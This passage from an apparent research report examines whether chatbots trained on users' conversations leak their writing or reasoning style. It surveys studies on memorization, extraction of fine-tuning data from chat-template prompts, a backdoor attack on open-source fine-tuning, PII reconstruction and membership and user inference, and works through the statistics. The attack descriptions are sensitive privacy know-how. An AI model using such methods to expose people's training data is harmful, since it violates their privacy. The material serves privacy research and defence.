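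The evidence for stability is fair when people repeat a task and poor when the task changes, and chatbot users change tasks constantly.

### Whether they are distinctive

The best evidence that people differ in how they make decisions comes from chess, where writing style can't be mistaken for decision-making style. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a neural network on 63.7 million amateur games from Lichess. Given 100 games by an unidentified player and 100 by each of 2,844 candidates, the network identified the right player 86% of the time. The researchers had removed roughly the first 15 moves of every game, because players memorize their openings, so the network had to rely on decisions made in less familiar positions.

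Differences in skill don't explain the result. Among players with ratings close to 1900, a smaller and more uniform group, accuracy was 92.6%. It fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates, and to 31% when the network, trained only on amateurs, had to tell top players apart. Later work did better on large groups. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) identified chess players among 47,864 with 94.4% accuracy, and players of Rocket League, a video game in which cars play soccer, among 2,000 with 86.7%. Mistakes also reflect individual style. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) trained one model per player and found that each model tended to blunder as its player did.

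Chess satisfies all three premises, but chat rarely offers as many comparable decisions. A hundred chess games contain a few thousand decisions, all made under the same rules. In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' tests, accuracy kept rising steeply until they supplied about 50 games per player, and few people bring a chatbot the same kind of problem 50 times.

Even within chess, a player's style depends on the situation. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual players' games as White into those that opened with the king's pawn and those that opened with the queen's pawn. On average, the network placed the two sets as far apart as it placed two different people. If one opening move can change a player's measured style that much, switching from debugging to a dispute with a landlord could change a chat user's style much more.

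The habits that psychologists have found sort people into only a few types, and a type shared by a third of the population identifies no one. Combining several habits would distinguish more people. Ten yes-or-no habits would allow 1,024 combinations. If the habits were independent of each other, evenly split across the population and measured without error, about 36% of the 1,034 users in the *PromptPrint* study would have a combination to themselves. Twenty such habits would single out nearly all of those users, but only about 39% of a million users. Real habits overlap and are hard to measure, so singling out the same share of people would take more habits.

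People are clearly distinctive when they make thousands of comparable decisions, but it is an open question whether they remain distinctive in the few dozen uneven conversations a typical log might hold.

### Whether anyone can read them from a log

Li and colleagues tested whether language models could pick up one person's reasoning from a record of what people said. They used Avalon, a game in which six players talk, vote and go on missions while hiding their roles, and two of them secretly try to make the missions fail. The researchers recruited 73 experienced players, chose one at random as the subject, and recorded 30 games in Mandarin. In five games the subject only watched, reasoning aloud from another player's point of view. In the other 25 the subject played, making notes after each round and a summary at the end.

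Each of 11 models wrote a profile of the subject's reasoning from the five games the subject had watched, then used that profile in four tasks on the other 25 games.

| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Player identification | Pick out the subject from six unnamed players | 10–24% correct, against 17% for guessing |
| Reflection alignment | Fill in the players' numbers missing from the subject's summary | Good with the subject's notes on each round, much worse without them |
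| Trace attribution | Fill in the numbers missing from those notes, round by round | 20–50% correct |
| Role inference | Work out everyone's hidden role as the game went on | Better with the notes than without, but most models struggled to name exact roles |

Only player identification directly tests whether a reasoning style can be recognized. A model could do well on the other tasks by following the game closely, without capturing how the particular player thinks. The best model at player identification, DeepSeek-R1, scored 24%, or 6 of the 25 games. Random guessing would do at least that well nearly a quarter of the time, and this was the best of 11 attempts.

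Li and colleagues conclude that most models relied on wording. Part of their evidence is a comparison with a simple program that matches texts by similarity and ignores the profile. GPT-4o chose the same player as this program 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 14%. Two unrelated guesses among six players would agree about 17% of the time, so the effect is modest even for GPT-4o. Their account of the profiles is more persuasive. For example, one weak model described the subject as "logical and objective", which could be said of almost any good player.

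The larger problem is that the researchers profiled only one of the 73 players. To show that people differ reliably, they would have needed to profile many players and check that each profile fits its owner better than it fits the other players. The 11 models also date from early 2025 or before, so their low scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

Researchers working on real chat logs have mostly looked for personality, which isn't reasoning style, since two extraverts may debug in different ways. But personality is a lasting trait, and researchers can check their predictions against a questionnaire. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained classifiers to place each person in one of three levels on each of five standard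 traits, and these beat random guessing in multiple cases. In conversations about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline, which would mean about 48% correct if the baseline were one in three.

Press accounts of the study give a top accuracy of about 60% but disagree about which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, lists agreeableness and emotional stability as the easiest and conscientiousness as the hardest. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) as the easiest. The accounts may disagree because ranking traits by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by improvement over a baseline. If most people score high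 on agreeableness, a classifier that always predicts "high" will look accurate.

RBC-Ukraine also reports that conversations about religion revealed conscientiousness, which suggests that the classifiers learned partly from what people discussed rather than how they thought. Even perfect predictions would sort people into only 243 combinations of traits and levels, so a million users would average more than 4,000 per combination.

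Other results suggest that chats reveal less about personality unless the chatbot tries to draw it out. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), 566 people talked to a chatbot. When it was instructed to draw out their personality, its estimates correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.44 on average. In a more natural conversation the correlation was 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found weak correlations in 555 interviews. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) built personality profiles from WildChat and a similar collection, and warns against treating them as reliable for any individual.

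The premise that reasoning style is visible in chat logs is therefore the least tested, although data for a better test exist. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT histories that more than 1,000 people donated. A researcher could take such histories, remove every step the chatbot suggested, paraphrase the rest, and test whether software matches Ana's debugging to her argument with her landlord more often than to a stranger's argument.

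## What a fine-tuned model repeats from its users

A person's chats may show a recognizable style even if a model trained on them keeps none of it. Someone who has only the model, and not the chats, can recover that style only through memorization, which is a model's retention of particular training examples rather than general patterns. Researchers have mostly tested for memorization by checking whether a model can reproduce its training text word for word. That is the easiest kind to detect, but a model can also retain what a text meant, a fact it contained, or the way its author wrote.

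### Four kinds of memorization

Suppose Ana types this to a chatbot: "ok so the boiler died AGAIN, 9 days now, im washing my hair w a kettle like its 1890 lol. can u write to my landlord mr okafor??" The table gives one output of each kind from a model trained on her message. (The message and the outputs are invented.)

| Kind | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | After someone types "ok so the boiler died AGAIN," it continues "9 days now, im washing my hair w a kettle like its 1890 lol" |
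| Semantic | "My boiler has broken down again. For over a week I have had to heat water in a kettle to wash my hair. Please write to my landlord, Mr. Okafor." |
| Factual | After someone asks why a tenant complained to Mr. Okafor, it answers "The boiler had been out for nine days" |
| Stylistic | "ok so the printer died AGAIN, 3 hrs now, im copying this out by hand like its 1450 lol. can u write to my teacher??" |

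Three of these definitions come from *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025). Verbatim memorization means the model reproduces an unbroken run of training tokens exactly. Researchers test for it by giving the model the start of a training text and checking whether it produces the rest. Factual memorization means the output has the same meaning or factual content as a training text but uses completely different words. Researchers test for it by checking whether the model can answer questions about that content. Stylistic memorization means the output shares surface features with a training text, such as formatting or overused words and phrases, but has different content.

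*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as semantically memorized if it means nearly the same as a training example, despite small differences in wording. This overlaps with factual memorization, but a semantic copy restates the whole message, while a memorized fact is a detail that the model can use in a new setting.

Only the verbatim output would be good evidence on its own that the model trained on Ana's chats, because hardly anyone else would write that sentence. Many people type the way the stylistic output does, so a model that had never trained on her chats might produce it too. None of the four definitions covers reasoning style. If a model debugged a new program by guessing and testing, as Ana does, but in its own words, the output would share neither wording nor content with her chats.

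### Learning a style without copying

Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing any document verbatim. To study this, they had GPT-4o invent events and write about each one as a news article, a social media feed, an encyclopedia entry, a corporate document and a blog post. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events. They then trained several open models on a mixture of about 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text.

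With enough repetition, the models learned to recite the endings of their training documents. Before that, their loss also fell for a time on fictional documents held out of training, including documents about events they had never encountered. Later, the loss on the held-out documents rose again while the loss on the training documents kept falling. So a model can learn something general about a set of documents before it can recite much of them.

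It is harder to say what the models learned in that phase. On multiple-choice questions about events in its training data, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 31.9% to 45.3%. It improved almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on questions about events it had never trained on, so most of the gain can't have come from knowing the facts. Part of it came from a flaw in the test. The answer "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions, whatever they were about, and about a quarter of the newly correct answers on trained events came from the model no longer choosing it. The rest could come from learning style, or names and plot devices that GPT-4o reuses. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they can't cleanly separate factual from stylistic learning.

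The models also sometimes learned to recite text without learning from it more generally. When the researchers trained them on short structured outlines of the events instead of full documents, the models fitted the outlines almost immediately but improved least on the questions.

Given these results, a company can't rule out that its model has learned something of its users' styles just by showing that it rarely recites their messages. But the results don't show that a model learns any one user's style. The fictional documents in the experiment were all in GPT-4o's style and made up about one in twenty training samples. A single user's share of a commercial dataset would be thousands of times smaller.

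### Sampling from the start of the chat template

Barbero and colleagues tested what a model repeats from its fine-tuning data when the prompt contains none of that data. They used OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They reasoned that the markers in a chat template usually appear only in the later stages of training, so a model should associate them with data from those stages.

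The researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter version only the markers that begin a conversation and open the user's turn, which a person's message normally follows. The model wrote a message itself, and then usually a reply. The researchers collected a million of these outputs. They computed embeddings of the outputs and of the roughly 939,000 fine-tuning examples, with question and answer joined, and found the training example closest to each output. They counted an output as memorized if the similarity was above 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading matched pairs at different scores.

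One output was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question and correct answer as a training example, but with different wrong options and slightly different wording around the answer. Its embedding similarity was 0.986. Its string similarity, which depends on how many characters must change to turn one text into the other, was 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Across 100,000 outputs, string matching suggested that the model had memorized a negligible amount. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts memorization by at least a factor of ten.

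Outputs that began from the user marker were modestly more similar to their closest training example than outputs that began only from the start-of-text marker, with average similarities of 0.892 and 0.857. The researchers also trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored close to the original on most benchmarks, but clearly worse on one that tests instruction-following. The extracted data therefore keeps much of the original data's usefulness to a developer.

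The tenfold figure is harder to interpret as a measure of risk to users' privacy. In one pair that scored 0.95, one problem is about Emily, who was 54 inches tall and has a brother, and the other is about Emily, who was 55 inches tall and has a sister. A company worried about competitors would reasonably call that a copy. But if Ana had written that she owed $54,000 and had a brother, an output with a $55,000 debt and a sister would reveal much less about her than an exact copy. There was also no comparison model trained without the matched examples, and some matches are standard textbook problems that any model might write.

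Embeddings also detect style poorly because they respond mostly to meaning. The polished version of Ana's boiler message would score high and the printer message would score low, although only the printer message sounds like her. String matching would miss the printer message too. The study shows that a model repeats much more of the content of its fine-tuning data than earlier tests suggested, but not how much of any user's style it repeats.

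The dataset also contains relatively little ordinary chat. It has as many examples as the Tülu 3 dataset and is probably largely the same data, only about a ninth of which came from WildChat. The matches that Barbero and colleagues discuss are math and common-sense problems. Such problems often exist in many similar versions, and the researchers found that this made repetition more likely.

The method doesn't apply directly to closed chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their providers' servers add the template markers, so a user can't start the model from an empty user turn. Barbero and colleagues note that an attacker might be able to imitate the markers, but they did not try it.

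### Whether masking protected the questions

The model's outputs began with the user's question, which loss masking should stop it from learning to write, so it matters whether OLMo 2's developers masked the questions. Barbero and colleagues explain that developers usually do, and report that they saw verbatim memorization "even if the gradients are masked", which implies that they believe OLMo 2's questions were masked. Researchers at the Allen Institute, which developed OLMo 2, had also helped write *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the paper that set out the masking rule. This evidence is indirect, so masking is probable, but only the code that trained OLMo 2 would settle the point.

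If the questions were masked, the model must have learned them some other way. Barbero and colleagues suggest one, which they call speculation. Training on an answer A to a question Q changes the model's parameters, and the same parameters also determine how likely the model is to write Q. For a small training step of size η, the change in the log-probability of the question is approximately

η · ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q).

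Each ∇ term is the direction to move the parameters to make that text more likely. If the two directions partly align, their product is positive, and training on the answer also makes the question more likely. If they oppose each other, the question becomes less likely. Training on "It is blue" could therefore make a model slightly more likely to write "wat color is the sky". The formula shows that a masked question can become more probable, but not that it becomes probable enough for the model to recite it.

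A simpler explanation is that the model learned the questions at another stage. Barbero and colleagues found that it was much more likely to repeat an example if similar ones appeared in the pretraining or mid-training data. Those stages usually train the model to predict every token, including those in the questions. If so, masking the questions during fine-tuning wouldn't help users whose chats a company had also used in mid-training.

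Researchers found a related effect in Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and never directly trains it to write the questions. Even so, many of the 142,770 training questions became more likely after training, some rising from a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and the model reproduced some of them word for word. The likelihood comparison covered only the training questions, though. Training on thousands of math problems probably makes a model more likely to generate math problems in general, so similar questions from outside the training set might have become more likely too.

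Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied a closer analogue of private user messages. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries, so patients' and doctors' names appeared in the input but not in the text the models learned to produce. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name.

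Fine-tuning reduced the number of names completed correctly in this test for three of the seven models tested. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 83 to 48. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 25 to 91 in one run, though the average over several runs was about 46, and its correct answers covered only about 15 different names both before and after fine-tuning. Words that appear only in the input can therefore affect what a model later writes, but the risk seems much smaller and less consistent than for words the model is trained to produce.

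### What attackers have recovered

The studies of masking measure what is in a model, while others start from an attacker with a particular target. Of the attacker studies, *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) is the closest to chat logs. Furukawa and Oprea extended medical and legal questions from Reddit into longer conversations in which invented people ask a chatbot for help with tasks such as writing emails to a doctor. The attacker can query the fine-tuned model and see its token probabilities, but cannot access its parameters or the model before fine-tuning.

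Knowing only a person's name, the attacker had the correct email address among its 50 best guesses for 15.9% of the people in the medical data, compared with 7.9% before fine-tuning. Dates of birth were almost never recovered, at 0.2% compared with zero before fine-tuning. The attack also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model that the researchers fine-tuned through Google's service, finding 13.2% of email addresses compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. So a third party doesn't always need a downloadable model, though most chat apps don't show token probabilities.

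The researchers put the personal details in the assistant turns because standard fine-tuning computes the loss only on those turns. This is fairly realistic, since a chatbot that drafts a user's letter will include their name and address. But it means the study measures leakage only from replies, not from masked user turns.

Success rates are much higher when the attacker has prepared the model in advance. The backdoor attack in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* needs only ordinary chat access to the fine-tuned model. In the best realistic case, with unmasked questions, the attacker recovered 76.3% of 5,000 training questions word for word. In a direct comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker recovered 39.6% from the tampered model and 9.1% from an untampered one, using the same instructions and thousands of samples. The 9.1% is more relevant to an ordinary chatbot, but it also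 comes from unmasked questions, which were general instructions.

A model that reveals little may reveal more after further training. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's emails, and then on unrelated text, which made the addresses harder to recover. Their attacker, who needed no real addresses, had the model guess addresses and then fine-tuned it on the 50 guesses it had assigned the highest probability. GPT-2 Medium then gave 63 of 100 target addresses correctly, up from 42.

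They also applied the same changes to a copy of the model that had never trained on the target addresses. That copy gave 13 addresses correctly both before and after, presumably because many work addresses follow from the person's name. The extra 21 addresses therefore depended on the earlier training. Gains across six small models ranged from 6 to 21 addresses. The effect weakened sharply when they paired names with random strings, and it almost disappeared when they had first used a method designed to make the model unlearn the addresses. An email address has a regular structure that helps the model reconstruct it. A style also has regularities, but the experiment did not test whether further training can recover one.

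Fine-tuning can also expose a user without any memorization. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 3,000 conversations about emotional situations. Its accuracy on a test of when to share personal information fell by 24.3% relative to the original model, while fine-tuning on math problems lowered it by only 1.7%. The affected models inappropriately shared details from the current user's tools, documents or stored memory. That person's chats need not have been in the training data, so this report does not count this as a leak.

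### Counting users as well as copies

Most of these tests measure how often a model repeats a text. An earlier study, *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021), also measured how many people had written it. The researchers trained a small neural network on 140 million sentences by 4.4 million Reddit users, then ran it over its training data and collected every sequence of words it predicted correctly. For each sequence, they counted the total occurrences and the number of different users who had written it.

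The network correctly predicted 3,757 sequences that each belonged to only one user. Of the 759 longest, 728 were sentences that an account had repeated between 50 and 34,372 times, mostly automated notices from bots. A model with the same design, trained only on news, predicted 159 sequences that were each unique to one Reddit user, so correctly predicting a unique sequence doesn't prove a leak.

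To deal with this, Inan and colleagues compared how likely each sequence was under the trained model and under a public model. For some models, they also removed every user whose unique sequences the model had predicted, then trained a new model on the remaining users. This second test is close to the definition of a leak used here, except that it removes a group of users at once. They describe a user as having "plausible deniability" when many others wrote the same phrase and the model could have learned it from them.

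### Three hard cases

Suppose Ana ends 300 of her messages with "toodles, and mind the geese", a phrase that nobody else uses. Inan and colleagues would record 300 occurrences and one user. If the model completes the phrase only because it trained on her chats, it has leaked a very small part of her writing style. The model could repeat the phrase without having picked up her spelling or sentence length, and a stranger who saw it wouldn't know that it was Ana's.

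Whether 300 repetitions would be enough depends on the training. That number was enough for many of the Reddit bots, whose text the network was trained to predict. If user turns were masked, the model would be trained to predict the phrase only when the chatbot copied it into a reply. Szep and colleagues found that for names appearing only in the input, the number of repetitions explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract a name.

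Suppose that Ana types "u" for "you", as thousands of other users do. A model trained on user turns will learn the habit, but removing Ana's chats would make almost no difference, so the model has not leaked anything about her. Now suppose that only Ana combines "u", "wat", double question marks and no capitals with a fondness for historical comparisons. If her chats made the model more likely to produce that whole combination, it would have leaked her style, even though each habit is common. Inan and colleagues' method would miss this because it looks for exact sequences of words, and the combination can appear in sentences Ana never wrote.

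Suppose Ana pastes in an email from her manager, Dana, and asks the chatbot to help her answer it. If the model later recites the email, a count of leaks by user would list it as Ana's, even though the style is Dana's. The leak may reveal something about Ana, such as who she works for, but not how she writes. Dana may never have used the chatbot, in which case she has no chats to remove and no setting to opt out of. Masking wouldn't reliably protect her either, because if Ana asks for a corrected or translated version of the email, much of what Dana wrote ends up in the reply.

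## How to test whether a person's chats were used

Knowing that a company trained on someone's chats can reveal sensitive information, even if the model never repeats them. If a clinic fine-tunes a chatbot only on conversations with people who have a rare disease, anyone who can show that a person's chats were in the data learns that the person has the disease.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genetics, where researchers showed that published statistics about a genome database could reveal whether a particular genome was in it. For a language model, the simplest test is to measure the loss on the text and guess that the model trained on it if the loss is low. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. "It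 is blue" has a low loss whether or not a model trained on it, and "wat color is the sky" may have a high loss even if the model did. Better attacks therefore compare the loss with a reference model's loss on the same text.

Membership inference on Ana's chats requires their exact wording, which few people besides Ana and the company have. The test is therefore more useful to Ana than to a stranger, if she wants to check whether the company trained on her chats.

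### User inference

User inference tests whether any of a person's text was in the training data, using other samples of that person's writing. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) were the first to try it on large language models, in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. Their attacker might have a few emails that Ana sent to a colleague, none of which the model trained on. If the model trained on her chats, it should predict those emails slightly better than it otherwise would.

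The attacker already knows that Ana wrote the emails and wants to find out whether the model was trained on her chats. Authorship attribution can't answer this, because even a tool that identified the author of every prompt wouldn't show which prompts a company had trained on.

The ideal test would apply the definition of a leak directly by fine-tuning many copies of the model with Ana's writing and many without it, then checking which group the suspect model resembles. Kandpal and colleagues ruled it out because it would take too much computation and the attacker would need enough of Ana's writing to both train and test the copies.

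They replaced it with an easier question: are the samples more probable under the fine-tuned model or under the reference model? Strictly, neither model wrote them. But if the training data included similar writing by Ana, the fine-tuned model should be the better bet. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the best way to choose between two such hypotheses. For any given rate of false alarms, the test that catches the most true cases is the one that divides one likelihood by the other. If the attacker has m samples x₁, …, xₘ and treats them as independent, the likelihoods multiply, so their logarithms add. Dividing by m makes people with different numbers of samples comparable:

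T = (1/m) Σ log [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ],

where p is the likelihood under the fine-tuned model, q is the likelihood under the reference model, and log is the natural logarithm. T is the average amount by which fine-tuning lowered the total loss on one of Ana's samples.

As an invented example, suppose the losses on three of her emails are 63, 87 and 45 under the reference model and 60, 85 and 41 under the fine-tuned one. The losses fall by 3, 2 and 4, so T is 3. Ben has never used the chatbot, but his emails give a T of 2.4 because fine-tuning made informal English in general easier to predict. The attacker chooses a threshold for T and guesses that everyone above it was in the data.

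### How large the signal could be

Kandpal and colleagues worked out how T depends on two things, the user's share of the fine-tuning data and how distinctive their writing is. Call the share a, and treat the data as a mixture in which a fraction a of the texts come from Ana and the rest from everyone else. Assume that the fine-tuned model reproduces this mixture exactly, and that the reference model exactly reproduces the mixture without Ana. (In their experiments, the reference was the model from before fine-tuning, which lacks everybody's data.)

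For any text, let r be the number of times likelier it is to come from Ana than from the other users. The ratio inside the logarithm is then

p / q = a·r + (1 − a).

Over a large number of Ana's samples, T settles at an average that lies between two bounds:

log a + KL < T ≤ a · χ².

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of log r over Ana's writing. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average of r over her writing, minus 1. Both are zero if she writes exactly as other people do, and grow as her writing becomes more distinctive.

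To prove the lower bound, we can drop the positive term (1 − a) from the ratio. This leaves a·r, which is smaller than the full ratio and has logarithm log a + log r. Averaging over Ana's writing gives log a + KL. For the upper bound, we can write the ratio as 1 + a(r − 1). The logarithm of 1 + t is never more than t, so the logarithm of the ratio is at most a(r − 1), which averages to a · χ² over Ana's writing.

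Suppose each sample is 100 tokens long. If Ana wrote one in 200 of the texts, a is 0.005 and log a is −5.3. The lower bound is positive once KL exceeds 5.3, or 0.053 per token, which means each of her tokens is on average about 5% more probable in her own writing than in other people's. If she wrote one in ten million, log a is −16.1 and the required KL rises to 0.161 per token, which makes her tokens about 17% more probable. The required KL only triples even though her share is 50,000 times smaller. A typical chatbot prompt is shorter, perhaps 25 tokens, and at that length the two percentages rise to about 24% and 91%.

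The upper bound on T is small when a person's share of the data is tiny. Suppose each of the 100 tokens is an independent choice between two options, and Ana takes the first option 50% of the time while other people take it 33% of the time. KL is then 6.1 and χ² is about 216,000. In a small dataset where her share is one in 200, T is at least 0.84, so her habits would give her away. In a very large dataset where her share is one in ten million, T is at most 0.02, so the same habits leave almost no trace.

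These bounds assume a model that fits the data mixture perfectly. Such a model would contain a complete copy of Ana's style, weighted at one ten-millionth, and would switch to it after seeing enough of her words. Real models have limited capacity and train on most texts only a few times, so they blur rare users' styles together, and T can fall below the lower bound. A model that trains many times on a small dataset can also overfit and push T above the upper bound. The bounds explain which users are at risk but can't give the risk for any real chatbot.

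### Results on emails, news and Reddit

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo models, which were small even in 2023, on the users' own text and computed the loss on every token. They trained on half the users in each dataset and excluded the other half. They also set aside a tenth of each person's texts as the attacker's samples.

Researchers usually evaluate an attack by plotting its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible score threshold. The true positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attacker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people outside it whom the attacker flags. The plot is called the ROC curve, and the area under it (AUROC or AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen person from outside it. An AUC of 50% is equivalent to guessing,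 and 100% is perfect.

| Dataset | What counts as a user | Users | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender | 136 | 88% | 4.4% |
| News articles | Website | 2,839 | 66% | 4.3% |
| Scientific abstracts | First author | 16,511 | 57% | 2.2% |
| Reddit comments | Username | 5,194 | 56% | 1.5% |

The differences are roughly what the bounds predict. Only 68 Enron senders were in the training data, so each wrote about 1.5% of it on average, compared with about 0.04% for a Redditor. Emails also contain names, addresses and signatures.

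That makes the 88% a poor guide to style. The news result has a similar problem, because about 11% of the articles exactly duplicated another from the same website. One site's disclaimer about care homes appeared some 3,000 times. When the researchers removed the duplicates, the AUROC fell from 66% to 59%. Reddit comments are the closest of the four to chat, and there the attack was barely better than guessing. This was even though the researchers had kept only people with at least 100 comments of 250 tokens or more, and hardly anyone writes to a chatbot at that length.

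The experiments also show what raises the risk:

- **Shared phrases.** The researchers created artificial users by taking real ones and inserting the same short phrase into all of their texts. Five repeated tokens raised the AUROC from 63% to 69% on news, and ten raised it from 56% to 65% on Reddit. Someone who ends every message with "toodles, and mind the geese" is in this position.
- **Number of training texts.** Artificial news users with 100 texts each gave an AUROC of 77%. With five texts each, the attack was almost at chance.
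- **Number of samples the attacker has.** On news, the AUROC rose from 62% with one article to 68% with 50. On Enron, a single email was enough for 73%.
- **Size of the dataset.** Extending the Reddit data from four months to six nearly doubled the number of users and cut the AUROC from 60% to 56%.

The attack scored about the same on a model with 125 million parameters (65.8%) as on one with 1.3 billion (65.3%). Both models are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

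Averaging over all of a person's samples worked much better than using only the sample with the highest ratio (87% against 71% on Enron). This suggests that the signal is spread thinly over many messages.

The attack also worked because the model overfit to the people in its training data, which ordinary checks can miss. During training, the loss on new text by those people kept falling, while the loss on text by other people rose. A developer who measures progress only on new messages from the same users would not see the rise.

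### What a positive result is worth

An AUROC summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds, but someone who wants to accuse a company, or expose Ana, needs to know how likely one positive result is to be correct. That depends on what share of the people tested had chats in the training data.

At the threshold where it catches 4.4% of the people in the data, the Enron attack wrongly flags 1% of the others. How often a positive result is right depends on how many of the people tested were in the data. If 5,000 of 10,000 people tested were in the data, the attack correctly flags 220 and wrongly flags 50, so a positive result is right 81% of the time. If only 100 were, it correctly flags four or five and wrongly flags 99, so a positive result is right about 4% of the time. In both cases the attack misses more than 95% of the people who were in the data.

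The 4.4% figure is uncertain because it represents three of the 68 senders in the training data, and 1% of the 68 senders outside it is less than one person. The news result is nearly the same, though, and comes from a much larger dataset.

For a big consumer chatbot, the calculation can overstate how useful the attack is. If Ana uses a chatbot that trains on chats by default, anyone who knows this can already guess that her chats were used, so a positive result adds little. The test reveals most when the group in the data is small, unusual and secret, like the clinic's patients.

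### Stronger tests on exact texts

Kandpal and colleagues' attack is simple, so its weak results on Reddit might reflect the attack more than the model. Later research on membership inference suggests that both affect the results.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA comes close to the ideal experiment by training many reference models, each on a random half of the examples, so that about half of the models have seen any given text. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on that text is more like the losses of the models that saw it or of those that did not. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models and used 128 as references for each attack.

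Even so, the AUROC stayed below 70% when the target model made the usual single pass over a dataset of suitable size. The largest model's AUROC was only 55%. Repetition mattered more than model size. In a test with ten passes over the same data, the AUROC rose from 57% after the first pass to 80% after the last. This puts fine-tuning data at greater risk, because models often train on it several times.

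Hayes and colleagues also found that an attack can sometimes identify a text as training data even when the text is very hard to extract from the model. Of the 1,000 texts the attack was most confident about, 713 were in the training data, but the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Even if a company truthfully says that its model never recites Ana's chats, a good test could still show that the model trained on them.

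Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, isolated the effect of a single text by rerunning the official mid-training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They used the same data in the same order, except at about 0.2% of the positions in the sequence, where they inserted new documents. The documents came in matched pairs, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in. The model that the Allen Institute had already released, which was not trained on any of these documents, served as the control.

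Training on a document once raised its likelihood more than its partner's in 85% of pairs. With the twin as the reference model, the AUROC was 76.7%, but the attack identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. No real attacker would have the twin, but anyone can download the model from before mid-training, and using that as the reference gave an AUROC of 60.3%. With no reference model, the AUROC was at most 56.6%. On average, 89% of the effect remained after the full official fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

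The average combines different results for different types of document. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type, the attack caught 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. They describe the posts as short and formulaic. Chat messages are short too, which is a reason for caution, although the figure again depends on the twin.

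Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted into the training data also became more likely, by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 more. An attacker testing whether a user's chats were used would therefore measure mostly this general shift, unless they had similar texts known to be outside the training data for comparison.

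This probably explains why extra samples helped Kandpal and colleagues so little. When Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 20 inserted documents with groups of 20 others, the AUROC rose to 99%. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found a similar effect on the pretraining data of a larger model. Single sentences gave an AUROC of 50%, while sets of 500 documents gave 94% for scientific papers and 71% for Hacker News posts. Pooling works in these tests because the model trained on the pooled texts themselves, and chance differences between texts average out. With fresh writing, a similarity in style doesn't average out. If Ben writes like the people in the data, 50 of his emails will mislead the attacker just as one would.

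Attacks on fine-tuned models have improved quickly. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* shows why the average log-ratio, which Kandpal and colleagues also used, loses information about whether a text was in the training data. After three passes of fine-tuning on 10,000 texts, the average loss per token had fallen by 0.393 for those texts and by 0.331 for similar texts outside the dataset. Most of the fall came from the model learning the subject. The largest falls were on technical terms common throughout the dataset, and they hid the small differences due to membership.

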